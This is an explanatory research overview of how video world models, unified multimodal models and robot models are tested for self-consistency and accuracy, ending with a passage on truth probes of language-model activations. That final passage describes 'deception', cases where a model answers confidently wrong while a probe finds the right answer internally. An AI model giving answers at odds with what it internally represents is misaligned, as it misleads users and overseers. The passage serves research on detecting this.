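Suppose a video begins with the camera facing a kitchen wall that has a door to the left of a window. The camera has a 90° field of view and turns on the spot by one degree per frame. Neighbouring frames share almost 99% of what they show, so each looks like a natural continuation of the one before. After 360 frames, the camera faces the wall again, but the door is now to the right of the window. No frame shows the door moving, because it was out of sight for most of the turn. A program that compares only neighbouring frames will miss the change.

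Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, give formal definitions of temporal coherence and world consistency. Let x(t) be frame t of a generated video, and let d measure how implausibly one frame changes into the next. The video is temporally coherent if

d(x(t), x(t+1)) ≤ δ for every t,

where δ is a tolerance. It is world-consistent if some permitted history of the world, w(1) to w(T), and some series of camera settings, π(1) to π(T), could have produced it. That is, a camera with setting π(t) could have recorded frame x(t) while the world was in state w(t), for every t.

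Neither property implies the other. The kitchen video is temporally coherent but not world-consistent. A film that cuts from a kitchen to a street is not temporally coherent, but it can still be world-consistent, because one world can contain both places.

Whether a video counts as consistent depends on which histories of the world are permitted. If those include builders moving a door within a few seconds, the kitchen video is consistent. It also depends on the camera's path, because a camera whose path isn't fixed might have ended up in a different kitchen. Revisit tests therefore mostly use scenes in which nothing should change, and they fix the camera's path. They still check only one consequence of world consistency, since nobody can search every possible history of the world.

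### Why similarity alone misleads

In a typical revisit test, the model receives a starting picture and a list of camera movements, such as "forward", "back" and "turn left". The tester picks two frames, one from before a detour and one from after it, where the commands put the camera in the same place, facing the same way. A program then scores how similar the two frames are.

A model that ignores the commands and barely moves will score very well. *R2M-Bench* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect within the output of a single model. It compares frames using DINOv2, a network that maps images with similar content to similar vectors. The average similarity between first visit and return was 0.916 for videos with little motion and 0.691 for those with a lot.

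R2M-Bench corrects for this with other pairs of frames from the same video. For every revisit pair, it picks a baseline pair about equally far apart in time that is not a return to the same view. It also takes pairs only a few frames apart, which show how similar the model's frames are when it has little to remember. If S(revisit), S(baseline) and S(short) are the average similarities, then

memory gain = S(revisit) − S(baseline)

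normalized memory ratio = (S(revisit) − S(baseline)) / (S(short) − S(baseline)).

The ratio is 0 when the return is no more similar to the first visit than any two frames that far apart, and 1 when the two are as similar as nearby frames. In the example above, the baseline similarity was 0.861 for the slow videos and 0.620 for the fast ones, giving memory gains of 0.055 and 0.071. The slow videos no longer scored higher.

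The benchmark combines 100 starting pictures with three routes: straight out and back, a movement followed by a turn, and a closed loop. Its eleven measures cover appearance, the identity of the place, the objects in it, local geometry, and whether Gemini 3.1 Pro classifies two frames as showing the same scene in a compatible state. The table gives the normalized memory ratios of the seven video models.

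| Model | Parameters | How it uses earlier frames | Overall ratio | Ratio for scene state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamX-World-Memo | 5 billion | Retrieves frames with an overlapping view | 0.706 | 0.654 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 8 billion | Retrieves frames with an overlapping view | 0.485 | 0.318 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 5 billion | Retrieves frames with an overlapping view | 0.403 | 0.300 |
| Lyra-2 | 14 billion | Retrieves frames by 3D geometry | 0.310 | 0.255 |
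| LingBot-World-2-Fast | 14 billion | Keeps frames in its context | 0.141 | 0.216 |
| LingBot-World-Fast | 14 billion | Keeps frames in its context | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| SANA-WM | 2.6 billion | Updates a running summary | 0.016 | 0.006 |

For comparison, WonderWorld, which builds an explicit 3D scene and renders views of it, scored 1.510. The ratio can exceed 1 because a renderer can draw exactly the same picture when the camera returns, while frames a moment apart differ slightly as the camera moves.

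The team that made the benchmark also made DreamX-World-Memo, the winner. Much of its lead comes from appearance, where its average ratio is 1.04. Over the other four groups of measures, it averages 0.62 and HY-WorldPlay 0.50, so its lead is about half as large. Its scores also drop sharply on the closed loop.

The correction for motion slightly weakened the match with human judgments. When six people rated 210 of the videos, their judgments of consistency had a rank correlation of 0.594 with raw similarity and 0.547 with the overall ratio. Both measures favoured videos that the raters thought had less motion, but the ratio did so less, with a correlation of −0.151 compared with −0.336 for raw similarity. A ratio near zero is also ambiguous, since a model can get it by failing to redraw the room or by hardly moving. And a model that redraws the room perfectly but stops its turn too early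 loses points for poor steering.

### Self-consistency or accuracy

A test can compare the return view with the model's own earlier frames or with pictures from outside the model. LoopBench, the benchmark in *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (Wu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026), uses the model's own frames. The camera travels from A to B and back, follows a triangle or a square, or turns on the spot, and the benchmark compares the return view with the view generated on the first visit. If the model generated a blue house at A, the house should be blue again when the camera returns, whether or not such a house exists.

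Revisit-Bench, introduced in *Learning to Retrieve* (2026), uses real footage of 300 places, 150 from each of two public collections. The model gets one real frame and a camera path that follows the original camera's movement and then retraces it. That starting frame is the reference for the return.

*SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a game engine, where the researchers can record any view they need. In the Continued Rollout version, every model receives the same rendered video of a place and generates only the last few seconds of the return. The benchmark then compares the model's final frame with a rendering the model never received. In the Full Rollout version, the model generates the entire trip from one image, and Gemini 3.8 Flash compares the first and last frames.

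| Test | Return view compared with | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| R2M-Bench | The model's own first visit, relative to other frame pairs | Self-consistency |
| LoopBench | The model's own first visit | Self-consistency |
| SceneMemBench, Full Rollout | The first frame of the model's video | Self-consistency |
| SceneMemBench, Continued Rollout | A rendering withheld from the model | Accuracy |
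| Revisit-Bench | The real frame given to the model | Accuracy, and consistency with the input |

The difference matters most where the model has to invent something. In 400 of the 600 routes used for Continued Rollout, the camera returns to a scene from a new position and may face a side of a building that was hidden until then. If the model draws a plausible wall without a gate, it does not contradict anything it has shown, but it loses accuracy if the wall in the reference rendering has one.

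### Geometry within one clip

A video can also contradict itself without returning to a place it has shown. In a picture, the height of an object is proportional to its real height divided by its distance from the camera. A car that appears 200 pixels tall at 10 metres should therefore appear 100 pixels tall at 20 metres. If it appears 150 pixels tall, the car would have to have grown by half, so the video is inconsistent. A program can check for this by tracking points on the car and estimating their positions in three dimensions. It can also check that the distances between points on a rigid object stay the same and that the object's path is plausible.

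These checks need no reference video, so they measure self-consistency. They are weaker than they look because another model estimates the distances, and it may make mistakes or smooth over an impossible shape. They also miss the inconsistency in the kitchen example, where every short stretch of video obeys the laws of perspective.

The local-geometry scores in R2M-Bench apply the same kind of geometry to two visits. A program matches distinctive points between the first view and the return view, then calculates how many of the matches a single change of camera position could explain. DreamX-World-Memo recovered the overall appearance almost completely, but its average ratio on these measures was only 0.44. A return view can therefore have the right colours and textures in an arrangement that doesn't fit the first view.

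### Giving the model a memory

Matrix-Game 2, the main model tested on LoopBench, generates video in chunks. It attends to six compressed frames at a time and discards older ones. Wu, Elflein and colleagues argue that keeping more frames would not be enough. The model finds a stored frame by comparing a query with that frame's key, a vector rotated by an angle that depends on the frame's time. In training, Matrix-Game 2 never attended more than five steps back. A much older frame has a relative angle the model has not learned to handle, so the model can have trouble finding the frame even when it is in memory. Averaging many old keys to save space doesn't help either, because vectors rotated by different angles partly cancel out.

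WorldTrace, the proposed remedy, needs no retraining. It removes the time rotation from each key before storing it, keeps distinctive frames intact, and merges similar ones. When the model attends to the stored keys, WorldTrace rotates each one as if its frame were no more than five steps old, and gives each memory slot its own position within that range.

WorldTrace raised the average DINOv2 similarity between first visit and return from 0.587 to 0.778 across twelve LoopBench conditions. The benefit was larger on longer trips. As out-and-back trips lengthened from 8 to 32 chunks, similarity fell from 0.805 to 0.422 without WorldTrace and from 0.891 to 0.750 with it. At 128 chunks, the figures were 0.251 without it and 0.698 with it. WorldTrace hardly helped with a full turn on the spot, where the score rose from 0.406 to 0.423.

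The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to better addressing, because the ordinary model had deleted its old frames while WorldTrace had kept some. A version that stored only averaged frames, at positions the model could handle, scored 0.576, slightly worse than no added memory. One that stored only intact frames scored 0.715. LoopBench also uses raw similarity, so a memory that kept the picture close to the first view throughout the trip would score well without the model having to recover a view it had left.

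*Learning to Retrieve* builds retrieval into the model through further training. The method replaces three in every four attention layers with layers that maintain a running summary of past frames. A gate uses the camera's position to determine what the model reads from the summary, and a trigger controls when the model reads selectively. To train the trigger, a program estimates depth in each frame, places the frame's contents in three dimensions, and marks whatever left the view and later reappeared.

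The table uses PSNR, a measure of how closely two images match pixel by pixel, to show what each part adds. A gain of 3 decibels halves the average squared error. The replay test measures accuracy by comparing the generated video with the recorded video of the same path. The loop test measures self-consistency by comparing the model's outgoing and returning frames.

| Version | Replay PSNR | Loop PSNR |
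|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10.03 | 10.32 |
| Running summary | 10.55 | 12.74 |
| … with camera gate | 13.88 | 12.76 |
| … with trigger | 14.02 | 13.11 |
| … with training on what reappears | 14.74 | 13.14 |

The running summary alone produced 86% of the total gain in self-consistency but only 11% of the gain in accuracy. The frames the model generated on its return matched its outgoing frames better, but both still differed greatly from the recording of the place. This result is less clear on the other image measures, one of which rated loops with a running summary slightly worse than loops with no memory.

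Even the full system has a replay PSNR of only 14.74, which corresponds to a typical error of about 47 brightness levels out of 255. On Revisit-Bench, adding a version of the method to SANA-WM raised the PSNR of the return frame from 15.52 to 17.29, compared with 16.85 for the best earlier memory system tested. The error in the camera's position also fell, from 0.383 to 0.246, so some of the improvement in PSNR may come from the camera returning closer to the right spot.

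### A scene represented and then lost

The memory experiments suggest a third explanation for contradictions, besides representation failure and alignment failure. The model may have represented the kitchen well while it was in view, then lost that representation because the frames dropped out of its context or a running summary overwrote them. Keeping every frame slows generation and uses more memory. In a speed test in *Learning to Retrieve*, a model that attended to its whole history took 0.43 seconds per denoising step at the start and 3.67 seconds once the video was 90 seconds long, and it ran out of memory at 95 seconds.

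WorldTrace is good evidence for this explanation because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. If better access to old frames makes a place look consistent when the model returns to it, the model could already draw the place consistently and lacked only the information. In R2M-Bench, the four models that retrieve old frames ranked highest, which fits the explanation, though the models also differ in size and training.

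Si and colleagues tested whether models depend on earlier frames, using one route in which the camera turned away and then back. They gave six models the same recent frames but removed the early frames that showed the target region. The similarity of the redrawn region to the true one fell for five of the six, from 0.717 to 0.415 for HY-WorldPlay and from 0.836 to 0.381 for Matrix-Game 3.5. They also covered the target region in the early frames. Matrix-Game 3.5 then failed to recover it, but covering an equally large area elsewhere did not cause this failure. On this route, at least, the models were redrawing the place from stored frames rather than guessing it from the surroundings.

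Some models also did much better with a supplied history than with one they had to generate. When Zing-World 0.5 was given the rendered history, it ranked third of six at recovering the content of a view it had seen. When it had to generate the whole trip, it ranked last of eight. The scores come from different measures, so only the ranks are comparable, but the ranks suggest that errors accumulated during the trip caused most of the decline. Zing-World may have drifted off the path, or its picture may have degraded until it held little content to recover.

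Loss of earlier footage from the context can't explain all the failures. Even with the whole history supplied and only a few seconds left to generate, the models were worse at generating a place from a new position than from one already shown. HY-WorldPlay's DINOv2 similarity to the true view was 0.929 for seen views and 0.699 for new ones. Si and colleagues chose the reference image more leniently for seen views, but when they applied the same rule to both, the six models' averages were still worse for new views on all six measures. Some of the difference arises because new views include surfaces that the earlier footage didn't show. The rest suggests that the models store pictures of a place and represent its layout only to a limited extent.

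A successful return proves less if the model stores old frames, because it can match its first view by copying the right one, much as a lookup table of 190 answers can give a consistent ordering of twenty towns. WorldTrace's dependence on intact frames is consistent with such copying. Returning from a new angle is a better test, because no stored frame shows that view and the model has to work out how the objects would look. Even then, the model can draw on its earlier frames, which it can't do when testers compare separate videos.

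When a video model returns to a room after the earlier frames have been deleted from its context, it has no state from which the right view could follow. This counts as a representation failure at the time of the return, but not earlier, when the model still had such a state. If the frames are still in memory but the model can't find them, the failure is closer to one of alignment. In both cases, the contradiction is poor evidence that the model never formed a coherent picture of the room.

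### Whether consistency defines a world model

*The Trinity of Consistency* (2026) defines a general world model by three kinds of consistency: between modalities such as text and video, in space, and over time.

A problem for this claim is that a model's world can be consistent but false. A video model trained only on films played backwards, with matching captions, would show smoke sinking into chimneys and broken cups assembling themselves on the floor. The kitchen door would still always be where it was, objects would keep their shape, and the captions would fit the pictures, so the model would do well on LoopBench. But someone who relied on it to predict what happens to a falling cup would be wrong every time.

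A defender could reply that consistency over time includes obeying the real laws of physics. The definition by Wu, Luo and colleagues allows this, because it can limit the permitted histories to those that obey chosen physical and causal constraints. The backwards films then fail because the standard now includes accuracy, though they would still pass if any lawful world were permitted. One can also say that the model has a good world model of a backwards world, just as a chess model has one of chess. On that view, consistency may show that a model represents some world, but only a comparison with outside evidence can show that it is ours.

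A model can also have a world model without producing consistent output. The taxi model trained on random walks had an accurate internal map of Manhattan, but it sometimes failed to track its position, so its routes could not all exist in one city.

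## Tests that compare a model's predictions across videos and media

A revisit test looks for a contradiction within one video, but some contradictions appear only when a tester compares separate videos. Suppose a model generates one clip of a car braking gently and another of the same car braking hard from the same speed. Each clip is plausible on its own, but the car takes the same distance to stop in both, which implies that braking harder has no effect on stopping distance.

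Testers can also compare a model's outputs in different media, such as a sentence and a picture that answer the same question, or the camera frames and arm movements that a robot's model predicts.

### Changing one physical detail

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on 319 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair come with the same real frame, which shows a road or a robot arm just before an action begins. The prompts describe the camera and the scene in the same words but differ in one physical detail. In one pair, a grey van drives alongside the car that carries the camera, and the car accelerates in one prompt and brakes hard in the other. Neither prompt states which vehicle ends up ahead, so the model has to predict this.

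Two experts reviewed 1,000 driving and robot videos and chose six kinds of detail to vary. The table shows how often the endings of the two videos differed in the right way, across the nine models tested.

| What changes | Example | Right difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Force or degree | Braking gently or hard | 40.4% |
| Spatial alignment | A gripper aimed at an object or slightly beside it | 30.9% |
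| Material or medium | A gripper closing on a block or a sponge | 23.9% |
| Obstacles | A traffic cone beside the path or in it | 15.5% |
| Timing | A gripper closing after it reaches an object or before | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | Braking on dry asphalt or ice | 14.2% |

A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged each video alone on whether it followed its prompt, obeyed basic physics and kept the scene stable. It then compared the two videos, checking whether the actions differed as the prompts required, whether the motion matched until the change and then diverged plausibly, whether the backgrounds matched, and whether the final states differed in the right direction. Its judgments matched human labels on 82% of decisions, about as often as people agreed with each other.

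| Model | Average for single videos | Average for pairs | Right difference in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0% | 51.7% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9% | 50.9% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0% | 38.6% | 21.0% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8% | 32.9% | 14.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 | 52.7% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| Wan2.2 | 46.1% | 28.4% | 17.2% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 51.7% | 27.0% | 10.7% |
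| CogVideoX 1.5 | 34.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |

The average for pairs makes the weaker models look better than they are. A model that returned the same video for both prompts would pass the background check every time and fail the other three, for a score of 25%. The four open models averaged 27.8%, hardly better. The last column shows more clearly whether a model's prediction responded to the change.

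Cai and colleagues emphasise that tests of single videos miss these failures, but their figures suggest that such tests miss only a small share of them. In 314 cases, all the single-video checks passed, and the outcome was wrong in about 26 of those (8.3%). Across all the models, roughly 2,100 pairs failed the outcome check. In nearly all of these pairs, at least one video had a fault of its own, which may only have been that the car did not brake as hard as its prompt required.

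Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond best to changes with striking visual effects. The highest-scoring subtask, changes of speed, reached 75.4%, while changes in an object's mass reached only 7.4%. Obstacles fit this explanation less well, because hitting a cone also has an obvious visual effect. The shared starting frame may also matter, because the same road can't look icy for one prompt and dry for the other. In some pairs, the model therefore has to follow a prompt that conflicts with the image, and a low score there may not mean that it lacks information about ice.

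### Two possible futures and one past

The starting frame also leaves many things undecided. If a car pulls out of a side street in one video but not in the other, the videos don't contradict each other, because the frame may not show whether a car was waiting there. A stricter question is what would have happened in a particular episode if the driver had acted differently, in which case the same car must pull out in both versions.

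*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) argues that current driving models do not predict what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. They receive only the footage from before the decision, so they predict a general future for the new action without using what actually happened next. Real driving footage can't supply the right answer either, because it shows only what followed the action the driver took. The paper therefore uses a simulator, which can run the same situation again with a different action.

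*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that a model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer such questions on its own, whatever its size or data. Its remedy is to start from the observed outcome and add the difference between the model's predictions for the two actions:

outcome under the other action ≈ observed outcome + prediction(other action) − prediction(actual action).

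Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres at one engine setting and 4 metres at a lower one. If the boat travels 12 metres at the higher setting, a current has presumably added 2 metres, so the boat would have gone about 6 metres at the lower setting. This approximation holds over short times when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. In four simulators, correcting the predictions this way raised the share of variation they explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no retraining. The models already contained useful information about the effects of actions, but the researchers had to combine the models' predictions correctly to extract it.

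Chance can also affect the results of *What-If World*, which uses one video per prompt. Video models start from random noise, so even two videos made from the same prompt would differ. One pair isn't enough to tell whether a model ignored the changed detail or produced an unusual sample.

### Fifty videos of the same event

Two generated videos of the same coin toss can correctly show different results, but a model that produces heads in 45 of 50 videos probably has the odds wrong. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) therefore used eleven video generators to produce 50 videos for each of 50 scenarios, with the same starting picture and prompt for every video of a scenario. In half of the scenarios, such as tossing a coin or spinning a wheel, the correct probabilities follow from symmetry or a calculation. In the other half, such as flipping a bottle, the researchers could list the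 possible outcomes but not their probabilities, so they counted how many of the outcomes appeared at least once.

For the first half, the score is the total variation distance between the model's outcome frequencies p and the reference probabilities q:

distance = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Multiplied by 100, it is 20 for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and 50 for one that always does. A die that always shows six scores 83.

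The eleven generators averaged 31.2, ranging from 20.5 for Cosmos 3 Super (the best) to 43.1 for HappyHorse (the worst). In the other scenarios, the generators produced between 41.8% and 71.7% of the possible outcomes. The highest figure, for LTX-2.3, leaves out 28% of the scenarios because too few of its videos had a readable result, so the rankings are rough.

Fifty samples from a perfect model would not match the reference exactly, but when Pu and colleagues simulated this, the average distance stayed below 9.22 in 99% of trials. Errors in labelling the videos are a larger concern. The labelling model's labels matched people's on 81.3% of videos with a clear outcome. If that rate is typical, mislabelling could account for at most about 19 of the 31 points, and it would reach that maximum only if every error made the generators look worse.

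This is mainly a test of accuracy, because the reference probabilities come from outside the model. But one part of the benchmark comes closer to testing self-consistency. The researchers added irrelevant text to a picture of a Galton board, in which balls drop through rows of pegs. The text can't affect the balls, so the predicted distribution should have stayed the same, even if it was wrong to begin with, but it shifted. When the researchers tilted a pencil, which does affect how it falls, the predicted distributions changed too little or in the wrong direction.

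### Outcomes a model can draw but rarely does

A generator with a skewed distribution may still be able to produce the missing outcomes. In another experiment, Pu and colleagues named an outcome in each prompt, choosing outcomes in proportion to their reference probabilities. This improved both scores for all four generators they tried. MiniMax H3's distance fell from 24.2 to 10.8, and Cosmos 3 Super's share of possible outcomes rose from 55.2% to 87.3%. But the generators produced the requested outcome only 38% to 58% of the time, so some of the problem lies in depicting an outcome rather than choosing one.

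The researchers also asked five language models that accept images to predict what would happen in each scene many times. These did no better than the video generators, with distances from 34.8 to 42.3. Pu and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models often describe a distribution more accurately than they reproduce it in repeated answers. A language model shows an alignment failure if it describes a coin as fair but nearly always predicts heads. Video generators can't be tested for this in the same way because they can't state their probabilities.

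Retraining gave a less encouraging result. Pu and colleagues trained five versions of Wan2.2 on videos of falling pencils, varying the share that fell to the left. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and one that already leans left should always fall left. The table shows how far the results were from these rates.

| Training videos in which the pencil fell left | Upright pencil | Left-leaning pencil |
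|---|---|---|
| No added training | 17.3 | 41.3 |
| 0% | 50.0 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| 80% | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 0.0 |

No version got both scenes right. More left falls in training led to more left falls in both scenes, as if the model had learned how often pencils fall left but little about why. The experiment varied only the overall share of left falls, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn the effect of tilt from pencils at many different angles.

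An older study may explain such behaviour. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated shapes that moved and collided according to simple mechanical laws. The models did very well on new videos within the range of their training data and failed outside it. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the closest training example instead of learning a general law, and that colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size and speed, then shape.

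A model that works this way could easily produce the two braking clips at the start of this section. It would draw on similar footage of a braking car for both prompts, with nothing to tie the two stopping distances together. That would be a representation failure, since the model wouldn't be using a single law for both predictions. It would also help to explain why *What-If World* found weak responses to mass and friction, which barely affect how the first frame looks. But Kang and colleagues trained their models on simple simulations, and neither of the 2026 benchmarks checked whether current generators copy in this way. A model with bad output may also still contain decodable information about physics.

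### Answering in words and in pictures

A unified multimodal model can both describe and draw pictures, so a tester can ask it for the same fact in text and as an image. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with GapEval, a set of 646 questions that can be answered in either medium. One kind of question shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. Another asks for the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, either by name or as a portrait. Wang and colleagues refer to nine unified models, but their results list eleven.

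Many models could answer in only one medium. On questions about world knowledge, Bagel, an open model, was right 88% of the time in text and 59% of the time in pictures. Drawing a face is harder than writing a name, so this difference doesn't prove that the model has two separate stores of knowledge. Checking whether the model gets the same questions right in both media is more informative. The table shows this for questions about editing a picture. The last column gives the share the model would get right in both media if success in one were unrelated to success in the other, which is the product of the first two columns.

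| Model | Right in text | Right in picture | Right in both | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.7% | 90.4% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 73.4% | 77.7% | 64.9% | 57.0% |
| UniPic2 | 66.8% | 58.8% | 51.9% | 39.2% |
| Bagel | 59.2% | 75.7% | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 62.1% | 46.6% | 28.5% | 29.0% |
| Show-o2 | 70.2% | 33.0% | 21.3% | 23.2% |

For four of these six models, the picture was about as likely to be right when the text was right as when it was wrong. This is surprising because some questions are harder than others, which alone should make the right answers coincide. One would expect this result if separate systems produced the text and the picture. It could also happen if a model worked out the right edit every time and then made unrelated slips in writing and drawing.

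Wang and colleagues give each model a gap score from 0 to 100. The scores range from 50.6 for GPT-Image-1 to 89.5 for OmniGen2. They are hard to interpret because a model can score high when it fails almost equally in both formats. On the counting questions, EMU3.5 scored 93 although it answered correctly only 3% of the time in text and never in pictures.

Their training experiment is better evidence of separate stores. They retrained three models on roughly 100 items, for example teaching them to treat a microwave oven as a rice cooker. Training a model to give the new answer in text hardly changed its pictures, and vice versa. Separate stores would produce this result, but training could also have altered only the last steps towards one output. The model would then have learned a new label for microwave ovens without changing any shared concept.

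*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test in a benchmark of 2,169 tasks. The model answers a question about an existing picture, such as how many people it shows. It also draws a new picture from the caption, and a judge answers the same question about the drawing. The model scores a point if the two answers match and are correct. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.9%, GPT-5.2 84.7% and BAGEL (the same model as in GapEval) 80.3%.

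These scores add little to ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro answered 98.3% of the questions correctly and drew 88.1% of the details correctly, and multiplying those figures gives 86.6%. D-DiT scores higher on consistency than TokenFlow, at 58.1% against 44.5%, but nearly all of the difference comes from its better drawing, because multiplying each model's two accuracies gives 56.2% and 43.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that D-DiT is more consistent because its design integrates the two abilities more closely.

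*Unison* also gives a model no credit if it miscounts five people as six and then draws six, on the grounds that consistency based on an error is meaningless. That makes sense for a measure of quality, but it discards the most useful evidence, because repeated errors like this one, and like GPT-4o's errors about facts, are a better sign of a shared source than repeated correct answers.

### Where the two outputs part

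Many unified models consist of a language model joined to a separate image generator. Their pictures may contradict their text because the right information never reached the generator. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested for this problem with 300 animals, plants and places. The unified models it tested recognised between 87% and 97% of these subjects in photographs. The researchers then asked for a picture of each subject, either by name or through a description that identified it without naming it. Every model drew less accurately from the description than from the name.

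The most direct evidence is a single case in which BAGEL received a description that pointed to the words "I Have a Dream". It worked out the phrase in its written reasoning and wrote a fuller prompt containing it, but the phrase did not appear in the picture. When the researchers gave BAGEL that prompt as a new request, the words appeared correctly. BAGEL could evidently both infer the phrase and draw it, so the failure came in going from its reasoning to the picture.

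Li and colleagues propose three causes. The language model does the reasoning, while the image generator learned mainly to produce good-looking pictures. The link between the two may lose part of a detailed conclusion by compressing it into a small number of vectors. Training data also rarely shows a chain of reasoning alongside the resulting pictures. Written reasoning sometimes helps the information reach the image generator. It raised BAGEL's score from 5.6% to 24.9% on puzzles such as drawing ducks and dogs with four animals and ten legs in total, but lowered it from 16.3% to 12.0% on implied quotations like the one above.

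One of GapEval's comparisons also fits the idea of a faulty link. OmniGen2 combines a language model with an image generator called FLUX.1-dev. The language model answered 86% of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text, but OmniGen2 drew the right answer to 36% of them, fewer than the 57% that FLUX.1-dev drew correctly on its own.

The contradiction is an alignment failure if the link between the language model and the generator loses information, and a representation failure of the whole system if the two learned different facts. The BAGEL experiment suggests that a tester can tell these apart by giving the model's written answer back to it as an explicit request. If the picture is then right, the fault was in the link. If it is still wrong, the generator may lack the knowledge or skill to draw it. Li and colleagues report this check for only one example, so it doesn't show how often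 each fault occurs.

### Matching a robot's plan to its prediction

Some robot models predict both the movements of an arm and the camera frames that should follow. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) studied whether the predicted movements match the predicted frames in two such models, Cosmos-Policy and LingBot-VA. Cosmos-Policy predicts frames and movements jointly, while LingBot-VA predicts the frames first and then infers the movements that would produce them.

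Their main measure compares the predicted frames with those that a simulator records after the robot carries out the predicted movements. They call this action-state consistency, but it measures accuracy. Successful attempts generally scored higher than failed ones. A randomly chosen success would outscore a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 88% for LingBot-VA. These figures cover only the tasks on which successes scored higher on average, so they overstate how well the measure works in general. On some tasks, such as turning on a kitchen tap, failures scored higher because the robot had stalled, and a motionless scene is easy to predict. Slow videos have the same advantage in revisit tests.

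A robot outside a simulator can't try each plan and return to the start before trying the next. Ruan and colleagues therefore also tested a method that uses only the model's predictions. The model proposes eight plans, each with its predicted frames. A program averages the predictions and selects the plan whose prediction is closest to the average. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, this raised Cosmos-Policy's success rate from 66.6% to 67.3%, while choosing plans by the model's own estimate of their value gave 67.4%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, the method raised LingBot-VA's success rate from 90.2% to 93.0%.

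The gains are small enough to be partly luck. The 0.7-point gain on RoboCasa is about eight extra successes in 1,200 attempts, and the 2.8-point gain on RoboTwin is about 14 in roughly 500. Success rates from that many attempts can easily vary by a point or more between runs.

The selection method also doesn't check whether a plan's frames match its movements. The eight plans contain different movements, so their predicted frames should differ even if the model is perfectly coherent. Choosing the prediction nearest the average favours the most typical plan, much as a majority vote favours the most common answer. The method would reject a plan that took an unusual route even if its predicted frames matched its movements exactly.

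## Looking inside language models

So far, the evidence about language models has come mostly from their outputs. To check whether a model that contradicts itself encodes a better answer internally, researchers train probes on its activations and compare the probes' predictions with the model's answers.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, for example, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked a language model whether Sting, once the singer of The Police, is a police officer. The model gave a high probability to "yes", but a probe of its activations rated "no" as more likely. The model may have had the right answer all along, but a probe can also be more accurate than a model's answers for less interesting reasons.

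### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements, or questions with proposed answers, that people have marked as true or false. They feed each one to the language model and record its activations at the last token, where the model can draw on all the earlier text. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. If h is the list of recorded numbers, a linear probe computes

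P(true) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that true statements get a probability near 1 and false ones near 0. The weights define a direction in activation space that researchers call a truth direction. The farther a statement's activations lie along this direction, the higher the probability the probe gives it.

The probe has an advantage over the model because it is trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the task, while the model often gets only a prompt.

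### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

Liu and colleagues compared probes with answers on the same questions, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Neither model had any post-training, so human raters can't have caused the gaps. For each question, the researchers noted how much probability the model gave to the right answer and how much the probe gave it. They then sorted the disagreements into three kinds:

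- In confabulation, the model is confident and wrong, and the probe is unsure.
- In deception, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do better on different questions, so one is often right where the other is unsure.

Only the second kind clearly fits the idea that a model contains a better answer than the one it gives. Liu and colleagues call this kind deception because earlier papers did, but they do not claim that the models intended to mislead anyone.

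The table shows the accuracy of each method on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with two options (SciQ), and true and false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK). The last column shows the accuracy of a weighted average of the two probabilities, where that average beat the probe.

| Questions | Model | Model's answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
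| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other with high confidence. Deception made up a significant share of the disagreements only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors of its own. Even there, the evidence for hidden answers is doubtful, because the models' answers were barely better than guesses. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the CREAK results substantially. The models may also have had a fixed bias towards one answer, like the small model that answered YES to every logic question.

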